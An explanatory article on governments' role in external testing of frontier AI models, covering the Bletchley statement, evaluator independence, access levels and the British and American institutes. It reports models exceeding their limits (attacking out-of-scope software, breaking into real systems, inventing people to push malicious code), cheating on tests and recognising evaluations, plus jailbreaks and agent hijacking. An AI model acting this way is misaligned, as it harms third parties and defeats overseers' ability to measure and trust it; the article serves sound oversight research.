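# Government responsibility for external evaluation of frontier AI models

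## What did governments agree to do about outside testing?

Government responsibility for external evaluation of frontier AI models is the idea that a state should ensure that outsiders test the most advanced AI models companies develop within its borders. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries and the European Union endorsed a version of this idea. It is set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement by the summit's British chair.

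The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten companies took part as well: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Google owns Google DeepMind, though the chair listed them separately.)

China is not on the list. A day earlier, it had joined 27 other countries and the EU in a broader statement on the risks of AI, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, had also called at the summit for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry later said he also attended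 the 2 November meeting, although Britain had not listed him. The ministry declined to say why China did not back the testing plan. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not suit China. China's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it objected to testing itself.

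### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. The Declaration's definition is similar but also includes some narrow systems that could cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a model that hasn't changed can stop being a frontier model as newer ones overtake it.

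Capability is hard to write into a law because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Legislators therefore tend to use training compute instead. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten, so a threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high as one of 10^25. Some laws also use training cost or the company's revenue. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but better methods let them reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes worse at identifying frontier models.

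An evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It is internal when the developer's own staff run it and external when anyone else does. Some outsiders are much more independent than others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, distinguishes outsiders whom the developer selects or pays from public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. The Bletchley statement does not define "external", so a consultancy that the developer picks and pays would seem to qualify.

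An audit is an outside check of whether the developer follows its own safety framework or the law. An evaluator might try to get a model to write working attack software, while an auditor might read the company's records and interview its staff to find out whether the company ran the tests it had promised and what it did with the results. The auditor may also test the model, and Stein and colleagues use "audit" to cover evaluations too. Brundage and colleagues argue that model tests alone cannot settle a company's safety claims, because risk also comes from its computing hardware and its governance. The governments at Bletchley spoke only of tests and evaluations.

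Pre-deployment testing happens before a developer releases a model to customers or the public, while the developer can still hold it back. Testing after release differs because by then users have found new uses and the developer has usually changed the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They also point out that a model can do harm through the company's internal use, without being released, and a scheme built around the release date will tend to miss this.

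Several governments now have an AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Britain launched its institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the summit. The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The case against self-testing, and for it

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that until the summit, only the companies had tested the safety of new models, and "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework" (UK government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023). This slightly overstates the facts, since outsiders had already tested some models at developers' invitation, but the concern is serious. A developer that acts on finding a dangerous capability in its own model faces delay and lost revenue, while much of the harm from ignoring it would fall on others. Outsiders who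 see only what the company publishes cannot tell under what conditions it ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues add that other industries have a poor record of checking themselves.

One objection to outside testing is that developers know their models best. They hold the training data and the internal workings of the model, they can test at every stage of training, and they employ many of the people with the relevant skill. Stein and colleagues, who favour a large public role, concede that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private ones. The governments at Bletchley accepted much of this argument. They left developers responsible for devising and conducting safety testing, a responsibility they had called "particularly strong" in the Declaration. Knowing a model well doesn't change its developer's incentives, but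 it does mean that outside testers need the developer's help and that outside tests should be done in addition to internal ones. At least one developer expressed a similar view at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called government capacity to measure and monitor models "critical".

### The key sentence

The commitment is one long sentence in which governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" and then add several qualifications.

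Governments recognised an "increasing" role in "seeing that" external evaluations happen, which is weaker than promising to act. Just before this, in the same paragraph, they said they "have a responsibility" for the overall framework for AI in their countries, but for evaluations they claimed only a "role". They set no date by which that role should have reached any particular size. The wording also doesn't oblige a government to run evaluations itself, as long as someone outside the company does.

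British accounts of the same summit went further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the result a "landmark agreement". The wording of the statement is equally consistent with the state leading the testing and with the state only making sure that testing takes place.

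The participants also did not settle what should follow when a model does badly. Some had suggested at the summit that developers should have to pass "gates" before release by proving certain models safe. The chair recorded this among the more ambitious policies for future sessions. Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* quotes the British government as saying that its own institute would not designate any system "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

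Governments' role covers models "developed within their countries", which assigns each model to a home government. In 2023 that was the United States for most models, because eight of the ten companies had their headquarters there. Mistral AI was in Paris and Google DeepMind in London. A government with no frontier developer in its country took on very little. The wording also leaves open where a model is "developed" if a company designs it in one country and trains it in another.

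Governments are to act "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks", so the Bletchley summit gave them no new power over developers. A government can compel a test only if its law allows it; otherwise, it can ask for one or change the law. The frameworks that participants described at the summit had little in common, so the same commitment could mean a statutory duty in one country and a voluntary request in another. Britain was preparing its response to a consultation on AI regulation, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the United States had voluntary measures and a new executive order.

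The participants agreed to collaborate only "as appropriate", and only with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Each government judges for itself which others are aligned. This wording fits the "like-minded" language of Sunak and Dowden, and it lets the participants work among themselves without explaining why they left out another state. The reference to capabilities narrows the group further, since a government without trained testers can contribute little to a joint evaluation. However, the participants also said they wanted to help developing countries build testing capacity.

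Governments should take international standards into account "where possible", but only those that are "established". A government can consider a standard and still depart from it. There were few to consider in 2023. In the same document, the participants planned to develop shared standards "in due course", which suggests that they did not think adequate ones existed.

The next sentence is firmer. Tests "should" address potentially harmful capabilities, especially those relevant to national security, public safety and significant societal harms, and take place before and after deployment. The participants did not specify how long testers should have, what access they need, or how dangerous a capability must be before anyone acts on it.

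### Countries where people use the model

Most countries will use frontier models developed abroad. For them, the important point is that the home government's role is "without prejudice" to any other government's duty and power to protect its own citizens from a model in use on its territory.

"Without prejudice" is a legal phrase that means leaving existing rights as they are. Suppose a company develops a model in California and offers it in Italy. The United States has the role of seeing that outsiders test it. Italy and the EU keep whatever powers they already had. They need not treat an American test as sufficient, and if their law allows, they may demand further tests, set conditions, or keep the model off the market. But they gain no new powers, so a country that had no legal authority over a foreign developer before Bletchley still had none afterwards.

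One model may have to go through several governments' tests, though the plan to share results could reduce this duplication. Governments "will plan to" share the outcomes of evaluations with other countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". This apparently includes any country where the model is going on sale, not just aligned governments. The reference to future deployment also implies that a country could receive the results before the model reaches its citizens, when they would be most useful. But the government holding the results decides whether sharing is safe, and its security service will be least willing to send abroad the findings that a foreign government would most want, such as how far a model can help an attacker break into computer networks.

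### Why the statement binds nobody

Under international law, an agreement between states is binding if they intend it to be. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, has recently been trying to set out how to determine that intention. *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) presented five draft conclusions in June 2026. If the text does not expressly indicate its status, the participants' intention is established from several elements, assessed together and case by case. Even an agreement labelled a "memorandum of understanding" can be binding. The committee has left the detailed list of indicators for a later session.

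The Bletchley statement has no clause on its own legal status, but nearly all the indicators suggest that it is not legally binding. It is headed "Statement by the Chair" and has no signature block, so it is the chair's account of what participants had acknowledged. Ten of the participants were companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty between states. The wording also suggests a non-binding document. Australia took part, and its foreign ministry's guidance, *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, reserves "agree" for treaties and lists non-binding substitutes for other treaty words, such as "will" for "shall" and "participant" for "party". In the Bletchley statement, "participants" recognised, acknowledged and planned. The word "agree" does not appear, though the press release and the Chair's Summary use it often. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer and consultant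 to the British foreign ministry, makes a similar distinction between "agree" and words such as "accept" or "decide".

So no government can take another to court for failing to have a model tested, and no developer has to give anyone access because its name is on the list. The text may still matter politically. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* recognises that such an instrument "may carry significant moral or political weight". According to the chair, multiple participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability". LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary, but that it was time to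 move quickly without laws.

### Four ways to discharge the role

Since "seeing that" evaluations happen leaves the method open, a government has four main options.

A government can do the testing itself, through an AI institute or another agency. This gives it first-hand knowledge and lets it use staff with security clearance, but it is the most demanding option. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees. Their closest parallel is aviation, where public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit and in collecting and judging the evidence.

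A government can require developers to hire outside testers. Developers then pay for the testing, and the state needs few testers of its own. But the outside testers depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

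A government can accredit evaluators by deciding who is competent and independent enough to do the testing, and remove those who do it badly. Stein and colleagues found that in the American regime for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, while public bodies judge only the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation and would need final government approval for its standards. Accreditation alone does not ensure that any testing happens, so a government would normally combine it with a duty on developers to use an accredited firm.

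Finally, a government can rely on another government's tests. For example, France could accept a British evaluation of a model from Mistral AI. For a small country this may be the only affordable option, and the plan to share results seems to allow for this. But a government that does this has to trust the other's methods and honesty, and the tests may not cover the risk that worries it most.

Most proposals combine these options. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those in which testers see some or all of a model's internal workings. They would have private firms, under public oversight, check governance and security and run most tests that only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the same division, with security-cleared public auditors for critical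 risks and private auditors for large numbers of standardised tests. The evidence for this division is suggestive at best. The nine cases show who does the auditing in other dangerous industries, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether it works.

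## What does an outside evaluator need, and who should it be?

An outside evaluation begins with choosing which harm to look for and ends with someone deciding what to do about the result. In between, the testers have to get access to the model, elicit its best performance, and score and report what they see. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes most of these steps, and the institute has since learned more, partly from a test that went wrong.

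### Scope and threat model

A threat model describes who might use an AI model to do harm, or how the model might do harm unprompted, and the steps involved. Evaluators design the test around it. If the concern is a novice who wants to make a poison, testers should write prompts as a novice would, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and models. To test for misuse by a well-funded group of hackers, they should give the model good tools and plenty of computing time. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between branches of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the rest.

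When a capability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills, and ask experts in the field whether the proxy is fair. Detailed threat models often draw on secret information about weapons or attackers, which gives a government an advantage.

Testers should also decide beforehand which results would alarm them. AISI writes up its methods, baselines and a draft report before it receives the model. This saves time when release is close and makes an unwelcome score harder to explain away.

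### Levels of access

An evaluator with only the interface that customers use can test whether a product's safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The American institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, which let them take over its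 session about half the time.

A refusal through the ordinary interface is poor evidence of what a model can do, because an attacker may later find a way around it. AISI therefore also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch the developer's other safeguards on and off. Testers can then measure the model's underlying capability and compare the results with those for the release version to estimate how much of the model's safety depends on its safeguards. AISI also wants to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), because a determined user might do the same.

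Reasoning traces are the text a model produces while it works through a problem. An evaluator can often use them to tell whether a model lacked the skill for a task or gave up on purpose, and whether it suspected a test. But a developer that penalises bad intentions in the traces may only teach the model to hide those intentions. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, therefore credited OpenAI for not doing this.

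A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has a copy of the model. An evaluator with the weights can retrain the model freely, study its internal activity for signs of deception that its answers do not reveal, and run tests that the developer cannot observe. Because the weights could be stolen, developers seldom share them. Open-weight models are the exception, as anyone can download them. AISI tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber capabilities were similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

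Internal documents and conversations with staff let an evaluator examine the company as well as the model. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR (2026) test models they were using internally and read unpublished evidence about how well they controlled their AI agents. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR made public, but had no editorial control over the report. In a separate review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, a weakness that no test of the model could have uncovered.

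### From elicitation to decision

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite prompts, fine-tune the model, get past its safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. They also have to decide how much computing power it can use. AISI has reported that raising that amount changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

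*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a demonstrated capability as a lower bound on what a model can do, because there is always another technique to try. If a model fails a task, a better-equipped user might still succeed with it. A government therefore can't take a low score as proof of safety, though a low score is stronger evidence after weeks of hard effort than after an afternoon. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

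AISI planned three tiers of testing. The light tier consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Worrying results lead to a standard tier of another one to two weeks, in which people try new attacks and read individual transcripts. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and can include experiments in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with existing tools such as a search engine.

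Another AI model usually does the grading, following criteria that human experts wrote, and AISI compares the model's marks with those of experts. Partial credit is useful because a government wants to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and, if not, how close it is.

The evaluator's report goes to the developer, ideally before release. A contract may limit what the public sees. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said that this did not change its conclusions. But it also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

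The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back, unless a law provides otherwise. AISI does not certify systems as safe, and in 2024 it explained that the science was too young.

### What government tests have found

AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so 3 in 10 probably understates its ability.

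The range was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

So AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run (11 of 11 and 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run by the newer model cost $168. But a set-up error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, their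 safeguards were off, and no security team was on duty to stop them. Even so, the range that had challenged the best model in April was no longer hard enough by the end of the year, so an institute that stops building new tests will soon be unable to tell the strongest models apart.

In September, AISI tested whether a model would attack things it had no permission to attack. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity task in a simulation of the internet, with the developer's cyber filters off. The model completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that such attacks still happened occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. Astra often asked for permission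 first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

OpenAI reported in its safety overview for Astra that, in its own tests, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, whereas AISI had found it worse. Both findings may be correct, because the two organisations used different tasks and AISI had removed some of the safeguards. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra was the safer model in this respect. Although this is a single case, it is a strong argument for outside testing.

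### Why the results are hard to interpret

Time is the simplest constraint. The three researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. To gain time, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of a model, but it would then have to show that this version is similar enough to the one customers get.

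Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. In April 2026, an AI agent in a sealed AISI test environment worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it treats nothing in the simulation as real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September result.

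Evaluators also have to deal with cheating. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. METR had the same problem when measuring that model's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, for example by finding hidden answers instead of solving the task.

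When METR counted those attempts as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is about 24 times the lowest figure and far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Each method has some merit. Finding the answer key does not show that a model can do the work, but finding and exploiting unexpected weaknesses is a skill that matters a great deal for security.

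METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-run trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A law that requires a model to stay below some score would have to specify how to treat cheating. Otherwise, the developer and the regulator could each choose the number they preferred.

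### When a test does harm

An evaluator who wants to know how much harm a model can do removes its safeguards and gives it tools, which also raises the risk of an accident.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

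AISI ended the runs within about an hour of the alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alarm came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation itself. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task appear unsolvable within its rules. The institute has since promised live monitoring, checks that each task is solvable, and internet access only where someone can justify it. It ran the December tests without internet access, which is safer but less realistic because a real attacker would have it.

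Private testers have had similar accidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, misconfigured an evaluation that was meant to run without internet access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations, after a mistake left another company's testing environment connected to the internet. The Hugging Face attack also began in an internal OpenAI evaluation. The danger comes from the kind of test, whoever runs it, so it is not a reason to leave testing to developers.

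If a company ran the test that caused such damage, the victim can sue it like any other business, and a public authority may act too. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

If a government ran the test, a victim's claim depends on how far that state allows people to sue it. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets a victim sue the government for its servants' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. The US Federal Tort Claims Act is narrower. It excludes harm from officials' policy judgements, claims that arise abroad, and the acts of independent contractors. Someone harmed by a contractor's test would probably have to sue the contractor, which might argue that it shared the government's immunity because it had followed instructions. Criminal hacking laws offer limited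 help because they generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and in these cases the model picked the target.

The developer, which supplied a model with its safeguards off, could also face a claim. A government that commissions tests should settle in the contract who compensates outsiders and who insures the risk. Otherwise each party has a reason to say as little as possible after an accident. AISI's admission that it had not revisited its policy on internet access quickly enough is useful to other testers, but a claimant's lawyer could also use it as evidence.

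### Government laboratories

A government laboratory has access to secrets and takes no money from developers, but its main weakness is capacity, because it competes for staff with the companies it tests.

One response is to hire a contractor. In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI, a private company, as its first independent evaluator (*Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*). Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities. A few months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. A government that contracts out its testing needs rules for what happens when a developer buys a stake in the company doing the testing.

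Government testers can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the firms they oversee. Where they test under voluntary agreements, a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. Ministers may also want the industry to grow. The British department that announced AISI's findings in December 2025 said in the same release that it would keep investing so that AI "delivers growth". AISI's published work contains no evidence that this has softened its results, and the September report on Astra suggests that it has not, but outsiders cannot see what an institute decides not to publish.

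### Private bodies and embedded evaluators

Private evaluators can grow faster and specialise, and their findings can serve as a check on a government's. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's own tests on real software, success on the easiest group of challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, in line with the jump AISI saw.

The difficulty is that the developer usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it. Anthropic, for example, will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate it. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR goes further and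 takes no payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies give it access and free use of their models. METR still needs the companies' permission to examine their models, but it has criticised Anthropic's risk report.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months. They can examine training, internal use and past incidents as well as the finished model. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

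The two companies have kept the promise to different degrees. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

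OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo will stay four months, but OpenAI can withhold information from it on grounds of security, feasibility or intellectual property. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to, though assessors can ask for more. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to an evaluator quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds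 Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, which seems right.

Access to staff does little for an evaluator if the staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

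UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank examiners work for the state and enter by legal right, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Legal power does not prevent capture either. David Beim's 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that some supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to adopt the staff's assumptions, whoever employs the evaluators.

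### Evidence from Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how much it matters who picks and pays the evaluator comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to choose and pay an auditor to check their emissions each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed these rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experimenters randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

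Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment supports the suspicion that evaluators whom developers choose and pay will tend to go easy on them. It cannot show how much each reform contributed, because the plants received them all together. AI also differs from the Gujarat case in several ways. Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity, so an engineer with the same instruments could show that a reading was false. In AI, honest evaluators can get different results from the same data, as happened with METR's three time horizons for one model. Random assignment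 needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, which is presumably why the plants cared what the auditors reported.

Pay may also matter less in AI than access. A central fund would remove the conflict of interest in Anthropic's payments to Faculty, but it wouldn't help METR, which takes no fee and still needs the developer's consent to see anything. For evaluators like METR, the equivalent reform would be a legal right of access and an official who assigns evaluators to companies.

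The repeat measurements should transfer more easily. A second team can re-run a sample of tests on the same version of a model and grade the transcripts again, at much lower cost than a new evaluation. It can check government testers' work in the same way. After the July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR independently review what had happened.

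## How do governments test models by agreement with developers?

The British and American institutes ask developers for access to their models. No statute gives AISI a right to see a model, and CAISI has also worked through voluntary agreements. This approach let both governments start testing without waiting for their legislatures, but testing depends on developers remaining willing. Events in September 2026 showed that it can also depend on another government's consent.

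### The British institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers growth and better public services at length, as well as risk. The institute's chair recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the whole department employed one AI researcher when he joined the government in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, had tested one frontier model before release, and planned to open an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. In September 2026, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, called the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

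Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A few months earlier, AISI had also listed psychological harm and the manipulation of people's beliefs among the risks it tested for. Because no statute defines the institute's job, ministers can change its emphasis with an announcement.

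AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. The article's author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and AISI tests Google's models. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Outside the United States, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to AISI for a safety assessment, and AISI published its results within a week. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

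AISI's testing record is impressive for a body that cannot compel developers to cooperate, but it does not cover every frontier model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in September that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models" that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

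In 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. CAISI then renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit the administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Executive Order 14409 has since added a separate federal process for models with strong cyber capabilities.

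NIST has announced these agreements in summaries that omit many important legal details. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the main terms of the 2024 memoranda. The institute would receive "major new models" before and after public release, do joint research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

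The 2026 announcement again includes access to models before and after release. It says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from across the government may take part in evaluations. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and support "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements".

Neither announcement mentions confidentiality or intellectual property. These terms determine whether CAISI may warn another government about what it finds, whether it may keep copies of a model's answers, and who owns a testing method that the two sides develop together. The announcements also don't specify how many days before release the company must provide a model, which version it must provide, who approves a public report, or what happens if the company breaks the agreement. The agreements may well cover some of this, but outsiders cannot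 tell from the announcements whether one company negotiated easier terms than another.

### What an agreement cannot do

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises AISI but concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

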